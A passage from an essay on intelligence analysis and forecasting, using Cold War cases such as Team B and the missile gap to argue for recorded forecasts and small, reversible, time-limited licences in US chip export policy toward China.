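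Rival analysis teams have a mixed record. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside critics known as Team B reassess the evidence on Soviet forces. The group was right to question the agency's assumptions, but its members already took a dark view of Moscow, and its forecasts were often worse than the agency's. It predicted about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union had. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that Moscow might have hidden one.

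Experiments help explain such results. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more widely when a member really disagreed than when someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. A rival team is therefore most likely to help if its members disagree with one another as well as with the official analysts, and if someone later checks which team was right.

The evidence is strongest for recording forecasts. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that people became more accurate when they gave numerical probabilities, received about an hour of training and worked in teams that saw their scores. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against events and found them accurate on the whole, though slightly underconfident.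 Most of these questions resolved within months or a few years, so the results are better evidence for forecasts of next year's chip output than for forecasts of China's aims in 2035.

During the missile gap debate, a panel advising the CIA predicted in late 1958 that the Soviet Union would conduct 20 to 30 more missile test flights by the following July. When the panel met again in August, there had been only 15, Parkinson and Potter report. It correctly concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. Writing down the forecast helped the panel improve its assessment, but its estimate of 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by late 1962 was still too high. Before the next Chinese model appears, officials could likewise choose tests and record how far behind they expect it to be on them.

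The case for reversible steps comes mostly from economic theory, which shows that waiting is valuable when a choice is hard to undo and better information is coming. Suppose the official at 40 per cent can wait six months, at a loss of 0.5, and will then know whether controls work. The expected loss is 1.5 from waiting and 2.8 from choosing now. Nvidia's experience offers some practical support, since it made smaller commitments on the H200 than on the H20 and lost far less.

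Few steps in chip policy are fully reversible. Washington can't recall a chip once it has reached China. It can grant a licence that it earlier refused, but by then Chinese developers may have moved to Huawei's software and may stay there. Small, time-limited licences avoid the worst of both problems if officials decide in advance what evidence would make them stop or expand sales.
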